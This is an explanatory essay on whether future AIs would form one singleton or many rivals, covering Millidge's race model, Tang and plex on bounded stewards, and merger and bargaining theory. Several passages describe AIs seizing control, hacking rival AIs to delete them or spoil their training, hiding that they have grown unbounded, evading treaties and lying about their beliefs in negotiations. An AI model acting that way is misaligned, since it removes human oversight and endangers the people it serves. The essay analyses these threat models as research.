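In an essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge tries to work out what would decide between two futures, which he calls AI monotheism and AI polytheism. In the first, a single AI controls everything. In the second, anywhere from a handful to an enormous number of AIs with roughly comparable power continue to compete and cooperate. He takes the position of a newly built AI that wants to dominate the world and considers what would make this easier or harder.

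The AI needs a lead, and it must improve itself quickly enough for the lead to matter. Suppose that every AI doubles its capability at the same steady rate once it starts improving itself. The leader's advantage over the next AI is then

*advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)*

A lead of three months could mean almost anything, depending on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Advantage from a three-month lead |
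|---|---|
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |

The advantage stays at this level because the followers keep doubling too. It grows if the doublings speed up, and it shrinks if self-improvement brings diminishing returns. For example, if each AI instead gains one unit of capability a month, after a year the leader has 12 units and its follower has 9, so the leader is a third ahead. After ten years they have 120 and 117, and the leader is less than 3 percent ahead.

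Millidge weakly doubted that AIs would improve themselves very quickly. When he was writing, training a new model seemed to take three to six months, which would allow very few rounds of improvement in a close race. Developers had also needed to double their training resources for each further improvement of the same size. As evidence for faster progress, he mentioned Moore's law, the long exponential growth in computing power, which as far as he knew hadn't required exponential growth in investment. He also acknowledged that an AI might learn new skills without being retrained from scratch. Most of this evidence comes from research done by humans, so it is weak evidence about the pace once AIs do most of the work.

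A leader also has to turn its advantage into control before the others catch up. Millidge thought that winning political power or cornering the market in computing would take too long if the race lasted only months, but that breaking into competitors' computers might be fast enough. The attacker could delete a rival AI or plant small, hard-to-find bugs that spoil its training. He judged that defenders generally have the advantage in computer security, especially with AI engineers to help them, but he suspected that a fully self-improved superintelligence would be a very powerful attacker.

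Defences that stop a dangerous AI from taking over would also stop a well-meaning one from disarming its dangerous rivals. Many safety measures therefore push the world towards having several powerful AIs, whether or not anyone has decided that this would be better.

An AI that has no chance of a sudden victory might still win slowly by growing a little faster than everyone else. Millidge compares this to strategy games like *Civilization*, in which a big empire gets more land, which brings more people and science, until nobody can catch up. In multiplayer games, the other players see this coming and gang up on the leader. He finds that the players usually settle into two alliances of almost equal strength and fight for the rest of the game. He expects AIs to contain one another in a similar way unless growth is extremely fast, although he calls confident predictions on the subject foolhardy.

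Millidge's three main factors (the size of the lead, the returns to self-improvement and the balance of attack and defence) affect whether one AI can conquer the others. They can preserve many AIs by making conquest hard, but they don't stop the AIs from merging and may even encourage it. Two alliances that can't defeat each other but keep losing resources in a war have all the reasons for a deal that Alexander gave his two superintelligences, and less hope of winning. Millidge saw that the AIs might be able to end the stalemate. The games are zero-sum and the real world often isn't, so he thought the obvious deal was to divide the universe in proportion to each AI's power, with every AI keeping its own goals instead of merging.

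### Would one large mind hold together?

Millidge took mergers more seriously in a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). He asked why the pharaohs never ended up ruling the world and answered, much as Dai did about companies, that generals and officials have aims of their own. Instead of relying on such people, an AI could send an exact copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. If this removes the difficulty of coordinating, minds might combine into much larger ones, as single cells once combined into animals, and at some point a mind might do better by joining the large one than by staying out.

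Millidge called the singleton a "fixed point", meaning that a world which reaches it never leaves, so the probability of having reached it rises with time. But a probability can keep rising without ever approaching certainty. If the chance of falling into a singleton is 10 percent in the first century and halves in each century after that, the total stays below 20 percent no matter how much time passes. The argument also requires that a singleton can't break up, and the same talk gives several reasons to think a very large mind might.

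AIs might form a joint mind for some purpose and dissolve it afterwards, much as slime mould cells gather into a single body to reproduce and then disperse to live separately again. This differs from a merger in Dai's sense, after which the original AIs no longer exist separately. It would suit AIs that wanted some of the benefits of merging without risking everything on one negotiation, although they would need a way to ensure that each got its resources back.

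Distance is harder to overcome. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a mind spread over a sphere several light-minutes across might complete one thought every few minutes. A mind that extended to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would need years. In practice it would have to send a successor to act there, and the successor's values might drift. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* also describes a sort of cancer inside the large mind, in which one part starts reproducing for its own benefit. A single agent's reach would then depend on how well it could keep its parts and offspring loyal. An AI that expected its distant probes to become rivals might not launch them.

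If these limits hold, they would keep agents across the universe separate even if every AI on Earth had merged. They give much less reason to expect AIs on Earth to stay separate, because light can cross the planet in a small fraction of a second.

Millidge also drew on ecology. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is mostly the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others evolve to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage. Each species also has limited energy, so it can't be good at everything. Ecosystems therefore stay diverse without anyone planning it.

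A reader commenting on the *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* objects that AIs can merge and copy themselves. An AI that gets more chips can run more copies of itself, which then go after still more chips. Plankton can't convert their competitors into copies of themselves this way. Another flaw in the ecological argument is that variety doesn't imply independence. Diversity in nature is a reason to expect many kinds of AI, but one owner could control them all. A liver cell and a nerve cell do very different jobs in the same animal, and one AI could likewise fill a thousand niches with specialized parts that all serve the same goal.

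### Tang, plex and the Culture

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, hopes AIs will become something between separate rivals and a single mind. In a recorded conversation with plex, a pseudonymous AI safety worker with a decade of experience, Tang compared this to how a larger cell once absorbed the ancestors of mitochondria, which now supply energy from inside cells. The result can look like one agent or many, depending on whether it is viewed from outside or within.

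Tang's AIs would be local stewards, each caring only about its own community. They would be bounded, meaning they wouldn't try to extend their power beyond that job. People would first get better control of present-day systems such as recommendation algorithms, and communities would use those systems to coordinate with one another. They would build the stewards only after that. Larger groups would settle what smaller ones couldn't, so no one at the top would have to work out a complete morality for everybody. Tang thought moral questions were far easier to solve within a small community than for the whole world.

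plex liked all of this except the stewards. A reasonably powerful AI that can partly rewrite itself will, on plex's view, tend to make itself more powerful, so staying bounded is unstable. Competition makes matters worse, because an AI that spends nothing on humans has more left over for growth.

A small example shows how quickly this could add up. Two AIs start with equal resources and double whatever they invest each year. One invests everything, while the other first gives a tenth of its resources each year to the humans it looks after. After ten years the selfish AI is nearly three times as large as the generous one, and after fifty it is almost 200 times as large. The generous AI has kept growing, but it now has about half a percent of the total. Whether that is fatal depends on Millidge's balance of attack and defence. If defenders have a big enough advantage, a small AI can go on looking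 after its humans alongside a much larger AI.

Plex also thought that a rule forcing every AI to look after humans wouldn't be enough. If each AI had to support 100,000 conscious people, competition would push them all towards meeting the requirement with the fewest resources. And since AIs can be more or less bounded, one could move a little further than its neighbours, and plex thought this would be much easier to conceal than to detect.

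Tang answered with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which governments phased out Freon and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Tang argued that the treaty's deadlines forced companies to develop good replacements, which they didn't have when the deadlines were set. Investors might likewise abandon unbounded AIs, Tang suggested, if everybody knew that bounded ones were safer and more profitable. plex replied that unbounded AIs would pay much better, and that no country had ever held back a technology of comparable economic and military importance. Tang's example shows that governments can move an industry before the alternative is cheap, but an unbounded AI might help its developer evade a treaty, which Freon couldn't do for its makers.

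The two also discussed the Culture, the civilization in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, where humans live comfortably among very powerful AIs called Minds. plex counts the Culture as a kind of singleton, although it looks like the best-known example of a good future with many separate AIs, since each Mind has its own personality and often its own ship. In plex's view, the Minds have something like a values handshake or merged values, and they would unite to stop any Mind that started doing something repulsive. plex considers the Culture a reasonably successful utopia.

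On this reading, the humans in the novels are safe because the Minds agree about how to treat them, and having many Minds would not protect anyone without that agreement. Tang accepted much of this, saying that a peaceful community with good institutions could still lose if somebody arrived with the equivalent of an ironclad warship and nobody could punish them. By the end, both wanted a stable system at the top that prevents the worst outcomes and leaves everyone beneath it free to live as they choose. That system would also be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, provided nobody could overrule it.

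## What goal would a merged agent pursue?

Most writers on mergers expect the successor to maximize a weighted sum of its makers' utility functions. This choice needs a defence, because the AIs could instead tell the successor to help whichever of them is worse off, or to serve them on alternate days. Two mathematical arguments support the weighted sum, both starting from assumptions that rival AIs might well accept. But an agent that maximizes a weighted sum can behave very differently from the 60-40 mixture in Scott Alexander's essay, and the arguments need changing if the AIs disagree about the facts.

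### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to know how a society should weigh the interests of its members, and his answer applies just as well to AIs designing a successor. Suppose that each AI ranks gambles by their expected utility, that the successor does too, and that they all assign the same probabilities. Suppose also that the successor respects any agreement among the AIs, so that it is indifferent between two gambles if they all are and prefers one if they all do. Harsanyi proved that the successor's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs, with no negative weights. (It may also include a constant, which never affects a choice.)

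An example shows why. The paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI have a stock of uniform material, and each values every unit of its own product equally. Their successor assigns a utility of 6 to turning all the material into clips, 4 to turning it all into tacks and 0 to making nothing. What utility must it assign to an even division?

Under an even division, the paperclip AI would get half of the clips it could possibly have, which is exactly as good to it as a fair coin toss between all clips and all tacks. The thumbtack AI is indifferent between the two for the same reason, so the successor must be too. The coin toss is worth 5 to the successor (half of 6 plus half of 4), so the even division must also be worth 5. By the same reasoning, every other outcome is worth 6 times the fraction of possible clips plus 4 times the fraction of possible tacks.

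Under Harsanyi's conditions, the successor cannot value fairness for its own sake if neither AI does. A successor that added a bonus for fairness, and so valued the even division at 7, would prefer it to the coin toss, although neither of its makers cares which of the two happens.

### The argument from geometry

AIs that doubted whether their successor should maximize expected utility could reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. *A fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong post about people torn between several values, presents this argument and credits it to Stuart Armstrong. The argument requires only that the chosen policy is Pareto optimal and that the parties can choose between policies at random.

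Each policy the successor could follow can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the expected number of clips along the bottom and the expected number of tacks up the side. If one policy yields 100 of each and another yields 150 clips and no tacks, a coin toss between them yields an expected 125 clips and 50 tacks, halfway along the line joining the two points. Since the AIs can mix any two policies this way, the available points form a convex shape, meaning one with no dents or holes.

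The Pareto optimal policies lie on the upper right edge of this shape. You can draw a straight line through any point on that edge so that the whole shape lies on one side of the line. Some weighted sum of clips and tacks has the same value at every point on the line, and no point in the shape has a higher value. So every policy on the edge maximizes some weighted sum, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

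Sometimes the line touches the shape along a flat stretch, and then the weights alone don't determine what the successor will do. In the earlier example with two materials, wire makes twice as many clips as tacks, and sheet metal makes twice as many tacks as clips. Suppose the AIs agree on 110 clips and 80 tacks. The only weights that give this outcome the highest possible score are two-thirds for clips and one-third for tacks, and that score is 100. But 100 clips and 100 tacks also score 100, as do 150 clips and no tacks. The thumbtack AI should therefore not sign unless the deal includes a rule for breaking ties.

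The AIs could break the tie by specifying the point they agreed on. They could also draw lots, with an 80 percent chance of 100 clips and 100 tacks and a 20 percent chance of 150 clips, which has the same expected result. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the edge is curved and each set of weights picks out a single point.

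In 2008, Dai found a case where the AIs need the lottery. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another wants 60 percent to become staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they take half each or if fighting leaves neither with enough. Suppose an attempt to make the paperclips would succeed with probability 80 percent, and an attempt to make the staples with probability 78 percent. A successor that gives the goals equal weight will always make paperclips, so the staple AI will refuse to merge. Both AIs might accept a fair coin toss, which gives them chances of 40 and 39 percent. But an agent that maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss between two options to the better of the two.

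The AIs can still have a rational successor if they toss the coin before creating it. Both must give up their resources before the toss, because the loser will want to back out. A trusted device then tosses the coin, and the successor is an ordinary agent with the winner's goal.

### Would one set of weights always do?

A reader commenting on *A fungibility theorem* pointed out that a Pareto optimal rule may need different weights in different situations. Suppose the AIs want a successor that always makes equal numbers of clips and tacks. If it finds 100 units of a material, each of which can become one clip or one tack, it makes 50 of each, which fits equal weights. If it instead finds 100 units of an alloy, each of which can become one clip or three tacks, it makes 75 of each, which fits weights of 3 to 1 in favor of clips, so no single weighted sum describes this successor.

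Another participant replied that such a rule stops being Pareto optimal once the AIs consider all the situations together. If the two materials are equally likely, the equal-numbers rule has an expected yield of 62.5 clips and 62.5 tacks. The successor could instead make 100 clips from the plain material, and 25 clips and 225 tacks from the alloy, for an expected yield of 62.5 clips and 112.5 tacks. The thumbtack AI does much better at no loss to the paperclip AI, so both should be willing to drop the rule before they know which material they will find.

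This is a good reply if the AIs can choose a policy in advance for everything that might happen. But even very capable AIs can't list discoveries that nobody has made yet. They might therefore give their successor a procedure for settling new conflicts between their interests, and accept some waste in exchange for not having to foresee everything. Such a successor would act more like a constitution than a formula, and its behaviour would be harder to predict.

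### Utilities have no common scale

The weights are also harder to interpret than they look, because many different utility functions describe the same preferences. If you multiply all of an agent's utilities by ten or add fifty to each, the agent will make the same choices, just as a room stays equally warm whether you measure it in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

The units of two utility functions matter once the functions are combined. If the Astronomer counts each telescope as 10 instead of 1, it behaves as before when it acts alone. But in a sum with equal weights, the four telescopes that fit in the river valley now score 40 against 10 for the forest, and the Forester ends up with nothing. Multiplying a utility function by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until the parties fix the units, which they can do with a rule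 called a normalization.

A simple scale sets each party's worst feasible outcome to 0 and its best to 1. The Astronomer's best outcome is 14 telescopes and the Forester's is 12 square miles of forest. With equal weights on this scale, the successor puts telescopes in the desert and trees in the valley, as it did when it counted telescopes and square miles directly.

Now suppose the AIs discover a plateau with room for 100 telescopes and no trees. The Astronomer's best outcome becomes 114 telescopes, so each telescope counts for much less. Filling the desert with telescopes adds 10/114, or about 0.09, while filling it with forest adds 2/12, or about 0.17. The successor therefore plants trees in the desert, even though the discovery was somewhere else and neither AI has changed its mind about the desert.

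This rule also rewards exaggeration, because a party can gain by claiming that everything it quite likes is perfect and everything else is worthless. Another normalization scales the utility functions so that they vary by the same amount across the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Extreme claims make a utility function vary more, so this normalization scales it down to compensate. But the method works only if the parties agree on the probabilities.

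Choosing weights that benefit everyone equally doesn't avoid the problem, because comparing gains also requires a common scale. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld considers agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate but may reason in similar ways. He argues that they should all maximize the same weighted sum, with weights that give each of them the same gains from compromise, but he acknowledges that it is difficult to measure utility in a way that allows comparisons between agents. Two rival AIs can't discover the correct scale by studying each other's preferences, so choosing one is part of the bargaining over weights.

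### A weight is not a share

Even with the units settled, a weight of 60 percent doesn't give an AI 60 percent of anything. Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI have 100 units of uniform material, and each unit makes one clip or one tack. They take Alexander's 60-40 odds of victory and use them as weights:

*U = 0.6 × (clips) + 0.4 × (tacks)*

Each unit is worth 0.6 if made into a clip and 0.4 if made into a tack, so the successor makes 100 clips and no tacks. The thumbtack AI had a 40 percent chance of winning a war and now gets nothing, so it would be better off fighting unless the war were extremely destructive.

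The weights work like prices, since they fix how many tacks the successor will give up for a clip. What each party receives also depends on what the materials are good for. With 50 units each of wire and sheet metal, the same 60-40 weights lead to 100 clips and 100 tacks:

| Weight on clips | Uniform material | Wire and sheet metal |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 clips, 100 tacks | 0 clips, 150 tacks |
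| 40% | 0 clips, 100 tacks | 100 clips, 100 tacks |
| 60% | 100 clips, 0 tacks | 100 clips, 100 tacks |
| 70% | 100 clips, 0 tacks | 150 clips, 0 tacks |

With the two materials, any clip weight between one-third and two-thirds gives the same result. Just above two-thirds, the successor turns the sheet metal into clips as well and makes no tacks. Most small changes in the weights therefore have no effect, but a few leave one party with nothing. A mistake about the materials can do the same. If a unit of sheet metal turned out to make 1.4 tacks instead of 2, the 60-40 weights would leave the thumbtack AI with nothing.

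An AI that values every tack equally might still accept a successor that sometimes makes no tacks. Suppose one AI wants tacks, another wants clips, and neither yet knows which product their shared material will suit. There is a 50% chance that the material could make either 110 clips or 100 tacks, and a 50% chance that it could make either 100 clips or 110 tacks. A successor that values clips and tacks equally will make only the easier product. Each AI can then expect 55 of its favourite objects on average, compared with 52.5 if they split the material evenly. Both therefore prefer this successor beforehand, although one of them is certain to get nothing.

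AIs that want a guaranteed 60-40 mixture could give their successor a different goal:

*U = 0.6 × log(clips) + 0.4 × log(tacks)*

A logarithm rises ever more slowly, so each extra clip adds less than the one before. Another clip adds about 0.6 divided by the number of clips, and another tack adds about 0.4 divided by the number of tacks. With 100 units of uniform material, these amounts are equal at 60 clips and 40 tacks, so the successor chooses that split.

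The logarithm makes the successor more cautious than the two original AIs, whose goals are linear, meaning that they value every clip or tack equally. Suppose the successor can take a gamble that is equally likely to triple the material or to destroy three-quarters of it. The gamble would raise the expected result from 60 clips and 40 tacks to 97.5 clips and 65 tacks, so both original AIs would take it. The successor would refuse, because on a logarithmic scale the possible loss outweighs the possible gain. The logarithmic goal is therefore not Pareto optimal for AIs with linear goals.

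On uniform material, these AIs could do better by using equal weights and breaking ties with the 60-40 mixture. The successor would then take any gamble that raised the expected total, and would divide the result 60-40. With wire and sheet metal there would be no tie, and it would make 100 of each. The logarithmic goal does suit AIs that already value clips or tacks logarithmically, with the first ones mattering more than later ones. For them, on uniform material, the weights and the shares are the same.

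So the odds of winning a war don't by themselves determine the goal that a values handshake produces. The odds are 60-40 whatever the AIs value, but the goal also depends on how each AI values additional resources and what those resources can do.

### When the AIs disagree about the facts

All of this assumes that the AIs assign the same probabilities. Dai soon noticed that when they don't, his original plan to average their priors along with their utility functions fails.

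In his example, two AIs come across an alien safe with a combination lock. The next day, they can try combinations for one dollar per attempt. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Because their priors differ, each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each will try its own combination, which it expects to be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

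If the AIs merge first and average their beliefs, the successor gives each combination a 45 percent probability, so trying one is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35. Because this is less than 2, the successor leaves the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so neither will agree to merge. Dai concluded that standard decision theory suits individuals, whereas an AI may have to represent the beliefs and interests of a group.

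Some disagreements disappear once the AIs share their evidence. Suppose two AIs each toss a fair coin in private and see heads. Each gives a 50 percent chance that both coins landed heads, so the average of their beliefs is also 50 percent. But if they tell each other what they saw, they will both be certain. A successor that inherits everything its makers observed can combine their evidence instead of averaging their beliefs. Minds that have seen the same evidence may still disagree if they started from different assumptions, as the AIs at the safe did.

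Economists had studied this problem long before Dai. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) showed that if a group combines its members' beliefs in one step and their values in another, it will sometimes override a preference that all the members share, unless the method puts one member in charge. In 1995 Philippe Mongin showed that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people's subjective probabilities differ. A group with coherent beliefs and values then can't respect every unanimous preference of its members, apart from special cases such as a dictatorship.

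One response is that a group shouldn't have to follow every unanimous preference. Two people may both favour a plan for reasons that can't both be right, which economists call spurious unanimity. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler therefore proposed in 2004 that a group should have to follow unanimous preferences only about gambles whose probabilities its members agree on. They proved that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and its beliefs a weighted average of their beliefs.

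This is very close to Dai's abandoned proposal but doesn't rescue it. The AIs at the safe disagree about the probabilities, so the weaker rule allows their successor to leave the safe shut even when both want it opened. A government might have good reason to overrule its citizens in such a case. But two AIs deciding whether to merge can refuse, and they will judge the offer by their own beliefs, even if their agreement looks spurious to anyone else.

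### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, found that to use both AIs' beliefs and waste nothing, the successor must give more weight to the goal of whichever AI predicts events better. Suppose AI A gives a coin a 90 percent chance of landing heads, while AI B gives it 10 percent. The two have equal weights and are deciding how their successor should divide some uniform material. They could agree that A's goal gets everything after heads and B's goal gets everything after tails. Each AI would then expect to receive 90 percent of the material, compared with half under an even split.

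The two expectations add up to 180 percent, so at least one AI is mistaken. But neither has a reason to turn down the bet, because each thinks the other is wrong. Their successor's policy isn't Pareto optimal unless it offers every bet of this kind that both would accept.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses an example about a cake to show that no fixed set of weights can achieve this. Alice and Bob have a robot that will either give the cake to one of them or split it equally between them. Each gets a utility of 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green, although neither cares about its colour. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each has an expected utility of 27.

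A robot with fixed weights can't match this. If Alice's weight is below one-third, she gets nothing whatever the colour, and if it is above two-thirds, Bob gets nothing. Between those values, the robot always cuts the cake in half and each of them gets 20. At exactly one-third or two-thirds there is a tie, but even the best way of breaking it gives one of them at most 20.

Critch's theorem covers any number of decisions in sequence. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights *w*, the agent always chooses an action that maximizes

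*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂

Here *P*₁ is the probability of everything the agent has observed so far, given the actions it took, according to the first party's original beliefs. *E*₁ is the utility the first party would expect from the action if it had observed the same things. *P*₂ and *E*₂ are the same quantities for the second party. The expected utility of an action depends on what the agent will do later, so the calculation is recursive, starting with the last decision and working backwards.

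In the coin example, both starting weights are 0.5. After heads, A's goal has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's has 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If each AI is sure that every toss has the same odds it gave the first, a second head makes the ratio 81 to 1, while a tail returns it to 1 to 1. With linear goals and uniform material, a ratio of 9 to 1 is enough for A to get everything. With logarithmic goals, A gets 90 percent.

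The proof builds on the geometric argument by imagining a hidden coin tossed at the beginning of time. If it landed heads, the world works as A believes and A's utility function is the correct one; if tails, the same is true of B. The agent doesn't know how the coin landed, and uses the starting weights as the probabilities. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as maximizing a weighted sum of the utilities that A and B each expect, which every Pareto optimal policy does. The agent's observations are evidence about the coin, so the weights change by the ordinary rule for updating probabilities.

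But the coin is only a mathematical device. The agent gives more weight to one party's values because that party made better predictions about something else, not because the agent has discovered whose goal is better. Critch suggests that a person whose mind worked like this might feel they were finding answers to moral questions by observing the world.

### A compromise that may not last

Small disagreements can have very large effects if they come up often. Suppose A gives some recurring event a probability of 60 percent, B gives it 50 percent, and it happens 60 percent of the time. After 100 occasions, A's weight relative to B's has grown by a factor of about 7.5. After 1,000, it has grown by a factor of more than 500 million, and the successor pursues A's goal almost exclusively unless B's goal takes vastly fewer resources to serve.

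Both AIs would have accepted this risk because each expected to be the better predictor. An outsider who knew only the starting weights could be badly wrong about what the successor would eventually do. If one of the original AIs valued something humans need, a merger that seemed to protect it at first might not protect it a century later. The AIs could prevent this drift by fixing the weights permanently, but each would then give up bets it expected to win.

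*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) restates the theorem and tests it with a small program. The researchers built the program to follow the theorem as it moves around a grid on behalf of two parties who want it to reach different squares. One party believes that the program's moves always work as intended, and the other believes that they are partly random. When the researchers ran the program in worlds that matched each party's beliefs, it came to favour the party whose beliefs better explained what it observed. The experiment shows that a program can do the calculation on a very small problem. It provides no evidence about whether rival AIs would accept such a deal, because the two parties were descriptions that the researchers wrote.

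The proof is short and uses only basic facts about convex shapes and linear algebra, so the doubts are mainly about its assumptions. In the published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which was accepted by the machine-learning conference NIPS, one reviewer objected that people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto optimal one that is unfair to them. This objection is serious for human owners of a shared robot but weaker for an AI that wants only thumbtacks, although such an AI might still reject an unfair offer to gain a reputation as a tough negotiator.

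The same reviewer pointed out that the successor has to know what each party really believes. Lying can still benefit a party, though another reviewer thought the method would discourage it because a party whose stated beliefs predict badly will lose influence. In the earlier example of a single coin toss, with equal weights and logarithmic goals, if A honestly reports its 90 percent confidence in heads, it gets 90 percent of the material after heads and 10 percent after tails. If it reports 63 percent instead, it gets about 86 percent after heads and 29 percent after tails. Given what A really believes, the lie is as good as a guaranteed 77 percent of the material, while honesty is as good as a guaranteed 72 percent.

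Critch listed honesty among the problems the theorem leaves open. He also noted that the theorem assumes each party knows what the other believes and still sees no reason to change its own beliefs. If Alice thinks Bob has seen something she hasn't, she might offer him some of her weight in exchange for the information, and the theorem doesn't determine how much she should give up.

### Agents that can merge and merge again

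When another participant raised Critch's paper in a 2019 discussion, Dai thought the difficulty might go away for the right kind of agent. If merging is possible for AIs, he expected them to use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that combining two agents of a certain kind produces another of the same kind, just as adding two whole numbers produces a whole number. An AI society could then merge in stages without needing a new theory of rationality each time.

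He suspected that updateless decision theory might already have this property. An ordinary agent revises its beliefs as it learns and then does whatever looks best. An updateless agent chooses the best plan from its original standpoint, including how to respond to everything it might observe, and sticks to it. From that standpoint, the starting weights in Critch's formula never change. They appear to shift only when someone reassesses the plan partway through, after some of the bets have been settled.

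The hidden coin gives Dai's suspicion some support. In the imaginary world with the coin, the merged agent is an ordinary maximizer of expected utility, so it could merge with a third AI in the same way. According to Critch, his results extend to any number of parties, combined one after another in any order. But the merged agent must keep each maker's beliefs tied to that maker's values, so it can't form a single opinion about the safe and then apply a separate set of goals.

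Dai offered no proof, and said he hadn't spent much time on the question. Both he and Critch also set aside logical uncertainty, which is an agent's doubt about things it could work out from what it already knows but hasn't, such as a distant digit of pi. Two AIs with the same evidence and priors could still disagree about such things because they had done different calculations, and no version of the theorem covers bets on those disagreements.

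Critch's proof also assumes a clear boundary between the agent and the world around it, but other AIs might be able to copy a real successor or simulate it before dealing with it. Critch warned that without a good theory of such situations, the parties could unknowingly give their successor a policy that makes it vulnerable to extortion.

The theorem also doesn't determine how large the starting weights should be. A successor that pursues one AI's goal and ignores the other's is Pareto optimal too, because any change that helped the second AI would hurt the first. To rule out that outcome, the AIs need to consider what each could get by refusing to merge.

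## How would the rivals agree on their shares?

Two AIs that want to avoid a war can still disagree about who should benefit from avoiding it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used a simple bargaining model to ask why states fight when fighting is so destructive. The model applies to rival AIs with hardly any changes.

Suppose A and B are competing for resources worth 100. A would win a war with a probability of 60 percent, the winner would take everything, and the war would cost each side 10. A can therefore expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. A prefers any share above 50 to war. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 30, so A's share must be below 70. In general, if *p* is what A would win on average and the two *c*s are the costs of war, both sides prefer a deal when

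*p* − *c*ᴀ < A's share < *p* + *c*ʙ

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Every deal in it saves the 20 that a war would destroy, but the deals divide that saving differently. If A can make a final offer that B must accept or fight over, it will ask for almost 70, which gives it nearly all of the saving. If B makes the final offer, A will get barely more than 50, and most of the saving will go to B.

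Scott Alexander's 60-40 split falls in the middle of this range only because both sides would lose the same amount by fighting. If A would lose 5 and B would lose 25, the range would run from 55 to 85, and dividing the avoided losses equally would give A 70.

Fearon concluded that the fact that each side expected to gain from a war isn't enough to explain it. We must also explain why they didn't find a deal that was better for both. He considered three possible obstacles: private information that the sides have reasons to misrepresent, promises they can't be trusted to keep, and stakes that can't be divided.

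### Secrets

Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 85 percent, while B still puts A's chance at 60 percent. A insists on a share of at least 75 percent and B will concede at most 70, so they can't agree. This happens whenever the gap between their estimates is worth more than the two sides together would lose by fighting. Here the gap is 25 points and the combined loss would be 20.

Better prediction would remove some of these disagreements. Fearon distinguished rivals who have different information from rivals who reason differently about the same information, and he suspected that poor reasoning might be the more important cause of human misjudgements about military strength. If secret strength mattered a lot, a rational leader facing a surprisingly stubborn opponent would conclude that the opponent was stronger than it looked. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international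 crisis. If he was right, AIs that reason very well would avoid many of the wars that humans fight because of misjudgements.

But even an excellent predictor needs information, and rivals have reasons to hide it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about its enemy and knew how far its own army had improved. It was willing to compromise and would have gained by convincing Russia of its strength. But Russia had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and showing Russia the Japanese war plan would have helped Russia defeat Japan.

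The same difficulty came up in a LessWrong exchange about merging AIs. Suppose A's 85 percent chance of winning depends on a flaw it has found in B's defences. If A describes the flaw, B will repair it and A's chance will fall to 60 percent. One participant suggested that B could promise A a larger share in advance, to be given only if an agreed procedure confirms A's advantage. If B promises 80, A does better than the 75 it expects from war. B keeps 20, which is more than the 15 − 10 = 5 it could expect from fighting an opponent with that advantage.

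Another participant objected that B learns something useful as soon as A mentions a secret advantage, because B can start searching for the flaw. The secret might be a way of cheating on promises like this one. B could hardly prove that its promise was binding without exposing secrets of its own. The procedure would need access to both sides' secrets and control of enough resources to enforce the result, so the AIs would have to build something close to the merged agent before they could start bargaining over it. This is a serious objection to the idea that AIs would avoid war simply by comparing their strengths.

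AIs that agree exactly about the odds can still fight if one doesn't know how much a war would cost the other. Suppose A thinks that B's cost is equally likely to be 10 or 35, and A can make one final demand. B will accept a demand of up to 70 if its cost is 10, and up to 95 if its cost is 35. Demanding 70 gives A 70 for sure. Demanding 95 gives it 95 half the time and a war worth 50 the other half, which averages 72.5. If A is rational, it therefore demands 95 and accepts a 50 percent risk of war.

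B can't prevent this by announcing that its cost is 10, because it would say so whatever its true cost was. In July 1914, German leaders dismissed Russian warnings as bluster for much the same reason. If A could reliably inspect B's values, B would gladly allow it if its cost were 10, so A could infer from a refusal that the cost was 35. Unlike a war plan, this information doesn't lose its value once the other side learns it. Such an inspection may or may not be possible, but it would help here, while better forecasts of battles would not.

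### Promises and indivisible stakes

AIs with no secrets from each other may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each loses 10 by fighting. A wins 75 percent of the time if it strikes first, but only 45 percent if B does. A therefore needs a share of at least 65 to prefer peace to attacking first. B wins 55 percent of the time by striking first, so it needs at least 45. These shares add up to 110, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

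He doubted that surprise alone explains many wars between states. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought it more likely that the temptation to strike first narrows the bargaining range, which leaves less room for other mistakes.

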